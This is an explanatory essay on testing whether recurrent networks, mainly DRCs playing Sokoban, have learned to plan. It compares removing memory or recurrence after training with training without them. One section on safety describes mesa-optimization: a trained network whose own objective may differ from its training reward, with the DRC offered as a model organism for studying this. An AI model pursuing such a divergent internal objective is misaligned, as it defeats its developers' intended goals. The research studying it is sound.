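# Removing recurrence or memory after training versus training without it: two tests of whether a network has learned to plan

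## Recurrence, memory and planning in a network that plays Sokoban

A neural network can learn to play a puzzle game well without being programmed to look ahead. It may have learned to plan, working out a series of moves before making the first, or it may have learned many good habits. Its play alone often won't show which. One test is to remove its recurrence and memory, which would let it work on a problem over time, and see how much worse it plays. Much of the evidence comes from a family of networks called Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs (DRCs) playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced DRCs in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019).

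### Ticks and carried state

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Here the input is a picture of a game board and the output is a choice of move. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. Training adjusts the layer's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes those activations. In a feedforward network, activations flow one way, from input to output, through a fixed number of layers, so the network computes each move from the current picture alone. A recurrent network takes some of its earlier activations back in as input and applies the same weights again.

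"Recurrence" covers two things. A network can reuse its weights several times before making a single move. Each pass through the recurrent layers is a tick, so a network that runs three ticks per move gets three rounds of computation on the same picture. A network can also keep activations from one move to the next, which is called carried state, or memory. Extra ticks are like giving a human player longer to think before each move, and carried state is like letting the player keep notes between moves.

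A network can have multiple ticks per move without memory, for example if it runs nine ticks and then wipes its activations after every move. An ordinary LSTM (long short-term memory, a standard recurrent design from the 1990s) has memory but runs only one tick per move. In practice the benefits of ticks and memory overlap, because memory lets a network continue work it began several moves earlier. By its fifth move, a network with three ticks per move and carried state has had fifteen ticks to work on the level.

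### The game and its levels

In Sokoban the player walks around a grid of walls and floor and pushes boxes onto target squares. Stepping into a box's square pushes the box one square in the same direction, if no wall or other box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. In its general form the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 playing area. The agent (the network playing the game) earns points for boxes on targets and a bonus for finishing, and loses a small number of points with every move.

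The whole board is always visible, so the current picture contains everything that bears on the best next move except the number of moves left before time runs out. A network without any memory could therefore, in principle, play very well. Memory can't supply missing facts about the board, as it might in a maze that the player sees one room at a time. If it helps in Sokoban, it does so by preserving the results of earlier computation, such as a half-finished plan.

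Guez and colleagues released three sets of levels, which later studies also use. The *unfiltered* set comes from a random level generator and has 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. For the *medium* set, they trained a small network with one recurrent layer, resetting its state at every time step, until it solved around 95% of the easy levels. They then kept newly generated levels that this network failed to solve in ten attempts, 450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. For the *hard* set, they trained a larger DRC, with its memory intact, on a mixture of easy and medium levels until it solved about 85%. From a separate batch of medium levels, they kept the first 3,332 that the larger network failed to solve in ten attempts.

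This recipe fills the medium set with levels that one particular shallow, memoryless network failed to solve. The filter therefore puts both shallow networks and memoryless networks at a disadvantage. When a network with memory beats one without it on medium levels, some of the gap may come from how the levels were chosen.

### The DRC and the ResNet

Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a fairly ordinary network could learn to plan from model-free reinforcement learning, which trains by trial, error and reward without an explicit model of how the game responds to a move. Unlike earlier designs, their network, the DRC, does not have the structure of a planning algorithm built in. Its building block is the ConvLSTM, an LSTM whose activations form a grid. In the Sokoban network, every square of the board has a matching position in that grid, and each position holds 32 numbers, one per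 channel. A convolution applies the same small pattern of weights at every position, combining the activations there with those of the immediate neighbours.

Each ConvLSTM layer holds two such grids: a cell state, which retains information for longer, and an output. At every tick, the layer uses its inputs to compute multipliers, called gates, that determine how much of the old cell state is kept and how much new information is added.

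A DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times per move. Write iₜ for the encoded picture of the board at time step t, s for everything the layers hold (both grids, for all D layers), and f for one tick through the whole stack. The update is then

sₜ = f(f(… f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) …, iₜ), iₜ), with f applied N times.

The function f uses the same weights and receives the picture again at every tick. After the last tick, a small final network uses the top layer's output and the encoded picture to compute a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

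The formula contains both kinds of recurrence. The ticks are the nested applications of f, and the memory is the carried state sₜ₋₁. Each can be removed without the other, the memory by replacing sₜ₋₁ with zeros and the repeated ticks by setting N to 1.

Each layer in the stack has its own weights, so increasing D adds parameters. Increasing N adds computation but no parameters, so DRC(1,9) has as many parameters as DRC(1,1). Most of the research examines DRC(3,3), which passes information through nine layers in sequence before each move.

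| Network | Recurrent layers (D) | Ticks per move (N) | Carried state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | yes |
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | yes |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | yes |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| DRC(1,1), state reset at every step | 1 | 1 | no |
| ResNet | none | none | no |

The fifth row shows the network used to filter the medium levels. It runs for one tick and carries nothing over, so it is effectively a feedforward network.

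Removing the recurrence takes more than cutting each layer's direct connection to itself, because earlier activations also return by two other routes. The top layer's output at one tick goes into the bottom layer at the next. Each layer also receives a summary of its own previous output, pooled over the whole board, which lets information cross the grid faster than one square at a time.

The usual non-recurrent comparison is a ResNet, a deep stack of convolutional layers with skip connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output. It has no ticks, so each layer runs once per move with its own weights, and it carries no state to the next move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet with 3.07 million parameters, more than twice the 1.29 million in their DRC(3,3).

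Guez and colleagues point out that a deep feedforward network, such as a ResNet, could in principle run an iterative procedure within a single time step, with one stage per layer. However, it cannot store the intermediate results for use at the next time step. A ResNet therefore gains nothing from thinking steps, which are extra time steps on an unchanged observation before the agent may act. It produces the same activations at each of these steps, whereas a DRC continues its computation.

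### Plans, planning and search

Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach to deciding whether such a network plans. They looked for three abilities that a planner ought to have: coping with unfamiliar levels, learning from relatively little data, and doing better with more time to think. They defend this approach with a thought experiment about a deep network that has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude this network because nothing inside it looks like the program.

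Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the behavioural evidence incomplete because some other mechanism might produce the same behaviour. They characterize planning by what happens inside the agent. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions (plans), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. It doesn't need an explicit model of the world as long as it can predict consequences in some way.

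The rival explanation is that the network learned a heuristic, a rule that maps the look of the board to a move without representing any future sequence of moves. One such rule, "if a box is next to a target, push it on", works on many boards. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels on which it fails. In each level, one box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. Their DRC solved none of these levels without thinking steps at the start, and the great majority with them. It is not obvious how extra time would help a rule that maps the board directly to a move. However, the additional ticks might just extract better features from the board, and ruling that out requires examining the activations.

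The standard tool for reading information from a network's activations is the probe, a simple and usually linear model trained to predict a given quantity, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a particular square. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so researchers also alter the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

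Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as the sequence of the agent's future actions. By their definition, a network *causally represents* its plan if a simple model can predict those actions from the network's activations and if changing the activations changes the actions accordingly. Such activations are called a plan representation for short, and both groups found one in the DRC.

The two groups reached different conclusions about search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this. They had looked for a place where the network stores a value for each competing plan and had not found one. The number of thinking steps a level required also bore little relation to the number of positions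 that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. Bush and colleagues used probes to observe plans forming at each tick. They saw several routes at a time growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and saw the agent abandon a short route that turned out to be blocked in favour of a longer one. They concluded that the algorithm strongly resembles parallelized bidirectional search. The two groups had trained separate networks, for 2 billion and 250 million steps respectively, so some difference would not be surprising.

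In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the first group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the gap by tracing the process in the weights. Certain channels each represent one direction, and high activation at a square means that a box there will go that way. Some weights extend a box's path square by square from both ends. Obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path and erases it. When two routes compete, the channels suppress each other until only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. They now describe the algorithm as bidirectional search.

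The DRC meets their earlier definition of search if its way of selecting a path counts as evaluating plans. Its activations do not record path length, but it tends to select a short path because a short path connects the box and target first. Treating this as a comparison of plans seems more sensible than not, since the network rejects blocked routes and the remaining route determines the move.

### Why it matters whether a network plans

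Whether a network has learned to plan also matters for AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the base optimizer, the learning algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, from a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself runs an optimization process. A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, which is not guaranteed to match the one the network was trained on. Inner alignment is the problem of identifying that objective and making it match. A network that plans internally has to rank its plans by some standard, and that standard could differ from the training reward in situations that training never covered. Taufeeque and colleagues offer the DRC as a model organism of mesa-optimization, a small system for studying it. They report a harmless mismatch of this kind, in which training penalized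 their agent 0.1 points per move, but the values they found in the path channels do not depend on a plan's length.

An experimenter can test for this sort of planning by removing recurrence or memory in one of two ways. In a test-time lesion, the experimenter disables the component in a network that learned the game with it, and measures how well the network plays without further training. In training-time removal, the experimenter trains a network from the start without the component, and compares it with one that had the component all along. Tian (2026) notes in *Beyond receptive fields*, a study of networks that label sequences, that both can be called "ablation", the first in interpretability work and the second in papers that propose new architectures.

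## Deciding what is claimed and choosing a task that can test it

Suppose a researcher wipes a trained Sokoban network's memory after every move, and the network then solves far fewer levels. It is tempting to conclude that the network needs memory to plan. That conclusion could mean any of four things:

1. This trained network depends on its memory.
2. This trained network uses its memory to plan.
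3. No network can do the task this well without memory.
4. Training tends to produce planning when a network has memory.

The drop is good evidence that this network depends on its memory, but weak evidence for the other claims, which need different experiments. The same applies to removing repeated ticks or any other component.

### Which experiment tests which claim

Dependence on memory is a property of one particular set of weights, so it should be tested by disabling the memory after training. If the network then plays much worse, it was relying on that memory in some way. The main worry is that disabling the memory crudely can do extra damage by feeding the remaining layers numbers unlike any they received in training.

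A small drop is harder to interpret, because the network may have a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of transformers (the kind of network behind most language models), looks for backups by disabling a unit twice, first in the intact network and then in a network that has already lost the main components for the job. Disabling a backup makes little difference the first time but much more the second, whereas disabling an irrelevant unit makes little difference either time. A DRC needs a similar check, because a network with three ticks per move might compensate for lost memory by recomputing its plan at every move. The experimenter should therefore disable the memory alone, the extra ticks alone, and then both together.

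Neither a lesion nor retraining can show by itself that a network uses its memory to plan. The network would play worse after losing a half-finished plan, but it might play just as badly after losing more ordinary information. The evidence has to include a plan representation in the network's activations. A lesion can strengthen this evidence if the plan representation disappears along with the memory. The evidence is also stronger if the new failures occur mostly on levels where looking ahead matters, such as the blocked-corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built.

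To test the claim that no network can do as well without memory, the experimenter has to train networks that never had any. A single memoryless network that plays equally well refutes the claim. If all the memoryless networks tested do worse, the experimenter can safely conclude only that networks of this type and size, trained in this way, fell short, because a deeper network or a longer training run might still have succeeded.

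A claim about what training tends to produce is the hardest of these to establish, because one network is only one sample. The experimenter would have to train several networks with memory and several without, each from different random starting weights, and look for plan representations in all of them. Comparing scores wouldn't be enough, because a network without memory may score well by planning within its layers, and a network with memory may score well without planning.

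The difference between relying on something and needing it also matters outside research on planning. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), which concerns instruments that detect gamma rays, distinguishes the measurements a trained model relies on from those whose removal would still hurt performance after retraining. It recommends retraining the model without each measurement because the resulting loss is of more practical interest. That seems right for deciding which measurements to keep, but retraining produces a different network, which is a drawback for someone trying to find out how a particular network works.

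### The two costs as formulas

Write P(X, θ) for the share of test levels that a network with architecture X and weights θ solves. Let A be the full architecture and θ the weights it has after training. Let A′ be the same architecture with the component disabled. Let B be the architecture that the experimenter trains from the start without the component, and φ the weights it has after training. Then:

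lesion cost = P(A, θ) − P(A′, θ)

retraining cost = P(A, θ) − P(B, φ)

Both formulas start from the score of the intact trained network. The lesion cost keeps that network's weights and changes only how it runs. The retraining cost compares it with a network that has different weights and often a different design. Subtracting one from the other gives

lesion cost − retraining cost = P(B, φ) − P(A′, θ).

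The difference between B and A′ is how much better a network does if it trains without the component than if it loses the component after training. When B and A′ have the same architecture, this difference comes entirely from the weights. An experimenter could arrange this by resetting the state of a DRC(1,1) at every step, only at test time for A′ and throughout training for B. When B is a ResNet, its depth and larger number of parameters, which are unrelated to memory, also affect the result.

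Removing a component after training measures the drop in performance within a single network. Training without the component means comparing two networks, whose performance also varies by chance between training runs, so an experimenter needs several runs of each architecture to average out that variation. In either test, the drop can be negative if the network does better without the component.

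| Lesion cost | Retraining cost | What this supports | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The trained network depends on the component, and the alternative could not match it. | Whether the network uses the component to plan, and whether a better alternative would catch up. |
| High | Low | The trained network depends on the component, but the task can be done about as well without it. | Whether either network plans. The retrained network may plan by other means or not at all. |
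| Low | High | The component helps during training, or the trained network has a backup for it. | Which of these is true, and whether the alternative simply trained badly. |
| Low | Low | Good performance on this task does not require the component, and this network shows little sign of relying on it. | Whether either network plans by other means, and whether a backup hid the effect of the lesion. |

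A high lesion cost can occur with a low retraining cost. Tian, for example, measured a lesion cost about eight times the retraining cost in networks that label sequences. A low lesion cost with a high retraining cost sounds odder, but it could happen if memory made the game easier to learn and the finished network no longer needed it.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar result in a language model. When four features (patterns of internal activity) were set to zero while the model generated text, the behaviour under study still occurred at a rate of 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero brought the rate down to 0%. The paper attributes the first result to other circuits making up for the missing features. But fine-tuning starts from weights that developed with the features present, so it measures neither of the two effects above.

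### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a Sokoban network solves 90% of test levels, but only 30% when its memory is disabled after training. A network trained without memory solves 85%. Disabling memory therefore lowers the solve rate by 60 percentage points, and training without it recovers 55 of those points.

A researcher who only removed memory after training might report that memory adds 60 points, while one who only trained a network without memory might report that it adds 5. Both would be describing their results correctly, because the trained network relies heavily on its memory, but a network can learn to play nearly as well without any.

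We still don't know whether either network plans. Perhaps both do, with the first building its plan over several moves and the second computing a whole plan in its layers before each move. Perhaps the first plans and the second has only learned habits that solve 85% of levels. Or perhaps neither plans, and the first network uses its memory only to keep track of which box it is working on. Without that memory, it might switch back and forth between two boxes until time runs out. The network trained without memory might have avoided this problem by learning to always go for the nearest box.

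The 5-point average drop could also hide a large effect on a few levels. Suppose that only a tenth of the test levels require much looking ahead. The full network solves 90% of both these and the ordinary levels. The memoryless network also solves 90% of the ordinary levels, but only 40% of the demanding ones, so its overall score is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%. Training without memory then lowers the score by 50 points on the demanding levels, but by only 5 points overall. The size of the overall drop depends on how many demanding levels the experimenter includes in the test.

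### What memory is for when nothing is hidden

The problem discussed so far is that a network could use its memory for computation other than planning. A more basic problem is that memory also stores observations. An agent that can't see all of its surroundings has to remember what it saw earlier, whether or not it plans. How serious this problem is depends on the task.

The standard mathematical description of a task like Sokoban is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, a reward and a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing what happened earlier doesn't help predict them. In an ordinary MDP the agent can also see the current state, so the task is fully observed.

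*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the conditions under which an agent that sees everything relevant to the future doesn't need memory. If the agent has no deadline and discounts future rewards at a constant rate, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting point. The agent always has the same expected amount of time ahead of it, so it has no reason to act differently when it returns to a state. This reasoning fails when there is a deadline, because the best move on the last step is often different from the best move in the same position with plenty of time left.

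*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) states more generally that every MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't use memory. If there is a deadline, the policy must also depend on the time. The Sokoban picture doesn't show the time, so a network could make modest use of its memory by counting moves. An experimenter could rule this out by adding the number of remaining moves to the input.

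The theorem guarantees that an optimal memoryless policy exists, but not that its moves are easy to compute. Such a policy is in effect a huge table of the best move for every possible board. A network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to find the best move on a difficult board in a single forward pass. Memory would then help by letting it spread the computation over several moves. Apart from the matter of the clock, any benefit of memory in a fully observed task has to come from extra computation of this kind or from learning. For example, a network with memory may have more parameters or may be easier to train.

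A network with memory can also be harder to train. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten games that each come in a fully observed and a partially observed version. On the fully observed versions, they compared agents with and without memory. They call the difference in performance "Memory Bias". It measures how much agents lose by being trained without memory in games where memory has no missing information to supply. They tried seven kinds of memory, with five training runs each. Averaged over the games, the difference was negative for all seven, so agents did better without memory. This was true even though the networks had a connection that bypassed the memory, which in principle let them ignore it.

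Yet the trained agents used past observations. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each one affected an agent's estimate of future reward. Observations from the first two-thirds of an episode had a substantial effect in every game, although only the current observation should matter when the game is fully observed. Shuffling a few early observations, or adding noise to a single one, could change what the agent did much later.

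This makes it harder to treat a drop in performance after a lesion as a sign of planning. If old, useless information in memory affects an agent's decisions, wiping the memory may well disrupt them. Performance could then drop sharply even in an agent that would have played better if it had been trained without memory. A fully observed task removes the need to remember facts, but it doesn't guarantee that what remains in memory is a plan, or even useful.

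### What memory is for when something is hidden

In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridor junctions look alike. If the robot responds only to what it currently sees, it has to treat all those junctions the same way. Choosing randomly among several actions helps it avoid getting stuck in a loop, but to do really well it has to remember where it has been.

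They divide such an agent into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and the policy chooses an action on the basis of those probabilities. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, the estimator gives each state s′ a new probability:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o on arriving in s′. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall chance of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If an agent's belief state is correct, knowing anything more about its history would not help it earn more reward.

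Their small example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, which the agent recognizes when it gets there, and the other three look identical. The agent can try to move east or west. Each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the agent stays put if it runs into the end of the row. It is equally likely to start on any of the three non-goal squares.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
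|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After going east without finding the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After going east again without finding it | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

By now the agent is probably on square 4, past the goal, and should turn back. An agent without memory cannot distinguish this situation from the start, because its surroundings look the same.

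An agent that planned its route would need this estimate. But an agent can also find the goal easily, most of the time, by following the fixed rule "go east twice, then go west". Such an agent considers no alternatives and predicts no consequences, and it still has to remember how many moves it has made. Wiping its memory would ruin its performance as surely as the planner's. In a partially observed task, then, a large drop in performance after a lesion doesn't help much to tell planners from non-planners.

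Recurrent networks learn to estimate hidden states when a task calls for it. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, compared the memory of such networks with the correct belief state during training. As training went on, the memory shared more information with the belief state about variables that mattered for good decisions and less about irrelevant ones. Recurrent architectures that captured more of the belief state also earned more reward. A memory lesion in a task of this kind therefore has a good chance of destroying such an estimate, though it may also destroy other things.

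### The blind navigation agents

A navigation study shows that a memory lesion can be hard to interpret when the task hides a lot from the agent. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated copies of real houses without seeing them. Each agent knows where the goal is relative to its starting point, and it always knows its own position and heading. It has no information about walls or furniture, and no sensor for collisions. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

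The network is a three-layer LSTM trained for about 2 billion steps. In houses it had never been in before, it reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts, compared with 94.0% for a comparable agent with a depth camera. The blind agent's routes were less direct, with an efficiency score of 62.9% against the sighted agent's 83.0%. An attempt scores 100% if it follows the shortest possible route and 0% if it fails.

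Wijmans and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its memory by limiting it to the last *k* observations. At every step they set the LSTM's state to zero and rebuilt it by running the network through those observations alone. With *k* = 1, the agent had only its current observation and almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until *k* reached about 1,000, which is half the maximum episode length and corresponds to about 89 metres of travel.

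They sum this up as memoryless agents failing completely at the task. These agents had trained with unlimited memory, and the limit applied only during testing, so the summary could easily be misread as saying that agents trained without memory failed. The result is the effect of a lesion, a drop of roughly 95 percentage points at *k* = 1. It clearly shows that the trained agent depends on its memory, but not what an agent could have learned to do without it.

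The researchers point out that the limit puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation. Each rebuilt memory corresponds to an episode that began *k* steps ago in a different place, and an agent that had really started there might have acted differently. In a second experiment, they trained agents under the limit from the outset. These agents did better than the original agent did under the same limit, which suggests that part of the original agent's drop in performance occurred because it had not been trained with a short memory. Even at *k* = 256, the longest memory they could feasibly train, performance was still below that of the agent with unlimited memory.

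That shortfall is performance lost when the network is retrained, but it probably doesn't reflect the change in memory alone. Performance did not rise steadily with *k*, and the researchers suspect that their way of training with longer memories made learning less effective by, in effect, enlarging the batches of data the network learned from.

An agent trained without memory would presumably do badly too. The test routes exclude straight lines, so the agent generally has to get around an obstacle. Without memory, it can't compare its position with the one a step earlier, so it can't tell when it has walked into a wall. It would fail because it couldn't detect the wall, so its failure would be no evidence that the successful agents plan.

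Much of the agent's behavior looks like it follows a fairly simple rule. It spends most of its time close to walls, even though its training rewarded it for taking short routes. This resembles the Bug algorithms, a family of robot navigation methods inspired by insects. A typical Bug robot heads straight for the goal, follows the edge of any obstacle in its way, and heads for the goal again once it reaches the other side. As a benchmark, Wijmans and colleagues built a Bug agent that always knew whether to turn left or right at a wall. It reached every goal, but its efficiency was only 46%, so the trained agent was doing better than plain wall-following.

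Wall-following can need memory as well. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) describes one version, Alg2, that stores every point where the robot has hit an obstacle and reverses direction if it reaches one again. Another, DistBug, stores only the latest point. A robot that turns around whenever it reaches a stored point isn't comparing possible futures, although robotics researchers call these path-planning methods. Erasing the stored points could make the robot go round in circles, so this lesion could cause a large drop in performance.

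Two other experiments give better evidence of what the blind agent remembers. In the first, the researchers waited until the agent had reached a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent trained to use such memories. They sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. It reached 85.0% efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes cut through places the first agent had never been. In the second experiment, the researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when it used the memory of an untrained agent.

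All this makes a good case that the memory holds something like a map, but an agent with a map doesn't necessarily plan. It could use the map to imagine several routes and pick the best, or just to turn away from places where it had hit a wall. The researchers also tried to predict the agent's future positions from its memory. They did better than chance ten steps ahead, but not much further. Ten steps cover at most 2.5 metres, and anyone who knew that the agent was following a wall could probably guess roughly where it would end up. So the study leaves open whether the agent plans, even though lesioning the memory reduced performance by nearly the largest possible amount.

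### Separating the two uses of memory

The simplest remedy is to choose a task in which nothing is hidden, as the Sokoban researchers did. This is worth checking because it isn't always obvious. A single screen of the video game Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so researchers often give the network the last four screens at once. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) looked at a standard set of 49 Atari games and could not find one in which four screens left anything important hidden.

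When a task does hide information, the experimenter can give the network without memory the history as an input. Both networks then have access to the same facts, so any remaining difference between them must have another cause. Hausknecht and Stone tried this with a version of Pong in which each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. Their recurrent network saw one screen at a time and trained on sequences of ten, while a non-recurrent network received the last ten screens together. They concluded that recurrence was a workable substitute for a stack of screens but gave no systematic advantage in learning to play.

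Networks with and without recurrence scored similarly on average across nine ordinary Atari games, but individual games showed large differences in both directions. On Frostbite, the recurrent network scored 2,875 and the non-recurrent one scored 519. On Beam Rider, they scored 3,269 and 6,923 respectively. Arcade games mostly reward quick reactions, however, so recurrence might matter more in a game like Sokoban.

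Supplying the history works only when the relevant part is short enough. Wang and colleagues classify their ten games by how far back an agent may have to remember. In two, Breakout and Skittles, a fixed number of recent observations is enough. In the other eight, something from the beginning may still matter at the end. The blind navigation agents would need about 1,000 observations. Limiting their memory also can't separate stored facts from stored computation, because the LSTM makes one pass per observation, so a shorter history also means fewer passes.

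Another complication is that an agent's history contains its own past behaviour. If a network is shown that its last five moves pushed a box towards a particular target, it may be able to infer what it was doing and continue. In Sokoban, the history adds no facts about the board, so experimenters can give it to a memoryless network to test whether memory helps mainly by keeping the agent committed to what it has started.

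The paired games suggest a different approach, which is to measure the effect of memory in two versions of one task, with and without hidden information. In addition to Memory Bias, Wang and colleagues define an "Observability Gap", the amount by which an agent with memory does worse when part of the state is hidden. It follows from the two definitions that

score with memory, partly hidden = score without memory, fully visible + Memory Bias − Observability Gap.

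Two of the designs, a Gated Delta Net and a MinGRU, had almost the same score on the partly hidden games (0.469 and 0.471), but the scores alone don't show two differences that cancelled out. The Gated Delta Net's Observability Gap was smaller by 0.090, so it was better at inferring what was hidden, but its Memory Bias was more negative by 0.091.

An experimenter can make a similar comparison for the performance lost by retraining without memory, subtracting the loss in the fully visible version of the task from the loss in the partly hidden one. The difference is a rough estimate of how much memory contributes by storing facts. It is rough because memory's use for storing facts may interact with its use for planning. For instance, an agent that is unsure where the walls are may also have more to gain from planning.

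The drawback of making everything visible is that an easier task may not require the ability under study. Wijmans and colleagues looked for maps in the memory of agents with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory gave a better map than an untrained agent's by one measure and a worse one by another. They suspect that agents learn to build maps only when no easier solution is available. Something similar may be true of planning, so a good test needs levels that are fully visible but still too hard to solve with simple habits.

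With a fully visible task, an experimenter can also check directly whether a trained network's memory held the results of computation, by wiping the memory partway through a level and then giving the network some thinking steps. If its play recovers, it has probably used the current observation to recompute what it lost. The blind navigation agent could not recover this way, however long it had to think, because its current observation doesn't show where the walls are.

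## Removing recurrence or memory from a trained network

An experimenter can disable a trained DRC's memory by overwriting the carried state with zeros before each move, then count how many levels the network still solves. The result is easy to misread because the network has several routes for carrying information forward, and the remaining layers process the zeros like any other input. The experimenter therefore has to decide what to cut and what to replace it with, then find out what kind of damage the cut did.

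### Choosing what to cut

In a DRC(3,3), an experimenter can reduce the number of ticks, reset the carried state, sever an individual connection, or silence individual channels.

Reducing the ticks from three to one keeps the carried state, but the trained network does different work at different ticks, even though every tick uses the same weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that at the second tick, one group of channels extracts the agent's next move from the plan. By the last tick, another group has spread that move across the whole board for the final network to use. A DRC stopped after one tick could therefore have a sound plan and still fail to act on it.

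The experimenter can check this lesion exactly, because three time steps of one tick each are the same computation as one time step of three ticks when the picture doesn't change. If the experimenter cuts the ticks to one but holds the picture still for three time steps before every move, the network should play just as it did before the lesion. If it doesn't, the code has disabled something else as well.

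Resetting the carried state at every time step keeps all three ticks. Each move then resembles the first move of a new level, with nine layers of computation and no state from earlier steps. The memoryless DRC(1,1) that filtered the medium levels also had its state reset at every step, but it was trained that way and could adapt.

Each layer of the DRC passes both its cell state and its output to the next tick, and most of the information from earlier ticks travels through the output. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced components with their average values at the first tick of every time step, in all three layers. When they replaced the layers' outputs, the network solved no levels. Replacing the cell state lowered the solve rate by 21%, and replacing the forget gate, which controls how much of the old cell state survives, lowered it by under 3%. An experiment limited to the cell state and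 forget gate could therefore wrongly suggest that the DRC makes little use of memory.

This is close to a full reset of a trained DRC, and the network's play collapsed completely. But averaging any one of the three remaining gates also left the network unable to solve a single level, and those gates help to process the current picture as well as old information. One badly disturbed tick per move seems to be enough to ruin the network's play, so the collapse doesn't show how much of the loss is due to missing memory. A better test would reset the cell states and outputs together, try several replacement values, and include the controls described below.

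Silencing channels is the most selective method, because an experimenter can target just the channels that seem to hold the plan. A DRC(3,3) has 96 output channels, 32 in each layer.

### Choosing what replaces the lost signal

The next layer needs some number as input, so every lesion substitutes one signal for another.

Zero is the simplest substitute. It suits a full reset fairly well because recurrent networks usually begin each episode with their state at zero, so the network's training included that state, though only in opening positions. For a single channel, zero can be a poor choice. Suppose a channel stays near 0.9 on every square of every level, and a later unit switches on when the sum of this channel and a plan channel exceeds 1. Normally a plan signal of 0.5 is enough. Setting the constant channel to zero stops that signal from switching the unit on. The constant channel would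 then look essential to planning, even though it contains no information about the level.

Replacing a channel with its mean over many levels avoids that mistake. In the example, the mean is 0.9, so the replacement changes nothing. The mean keeps what all levels have in common and removes what differs between them. However, averaging many plans doesn't produce a plan. A channel that is strongly active on a few squares of each board may average out to faint activity almost everywhere, which no real level would produce.

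Memory contents sampled from another level have realistic values but describe the wrong board. The network may start carrying out a plan for boxes that aren't there and do worse than it would with no plan. Sampling is a good way to test whether the memory's contents have to match the level, but it is likely to exaggerate how much worse the network does without memory.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, propose using the constant that does the least harm. Write A_c for the network with the component held at constant c. The lesion cost is then

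P(A, θ) − max_c P(A_c, θ).

Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a smaller drop in performance than the best constant does. Any drop that remains can't be due to a badly chosen constant. Finding the best one takes some work in Sokoban, because a small change in c usually leaves the number of solved levels unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust c. The experimenter could instead look for the constant that makes the lesioned network's moves most like the original's, but that constant is guaranteed to do at least as well as zero or the mean only on that measure.

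Taufeeque and colleagues used another substitute when they silenced channels. At each time step they set a channel's earlier value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation, so the channel could hold recent information but couldn't store anything for long. Wijmans and colleagues similarly rebuilt their navigation agent's memory from its last few observations. Recomputed values are closer than zeros to the values that occurred in training, but the removal is incomplete because channels that still have their memory contribute to the new value.

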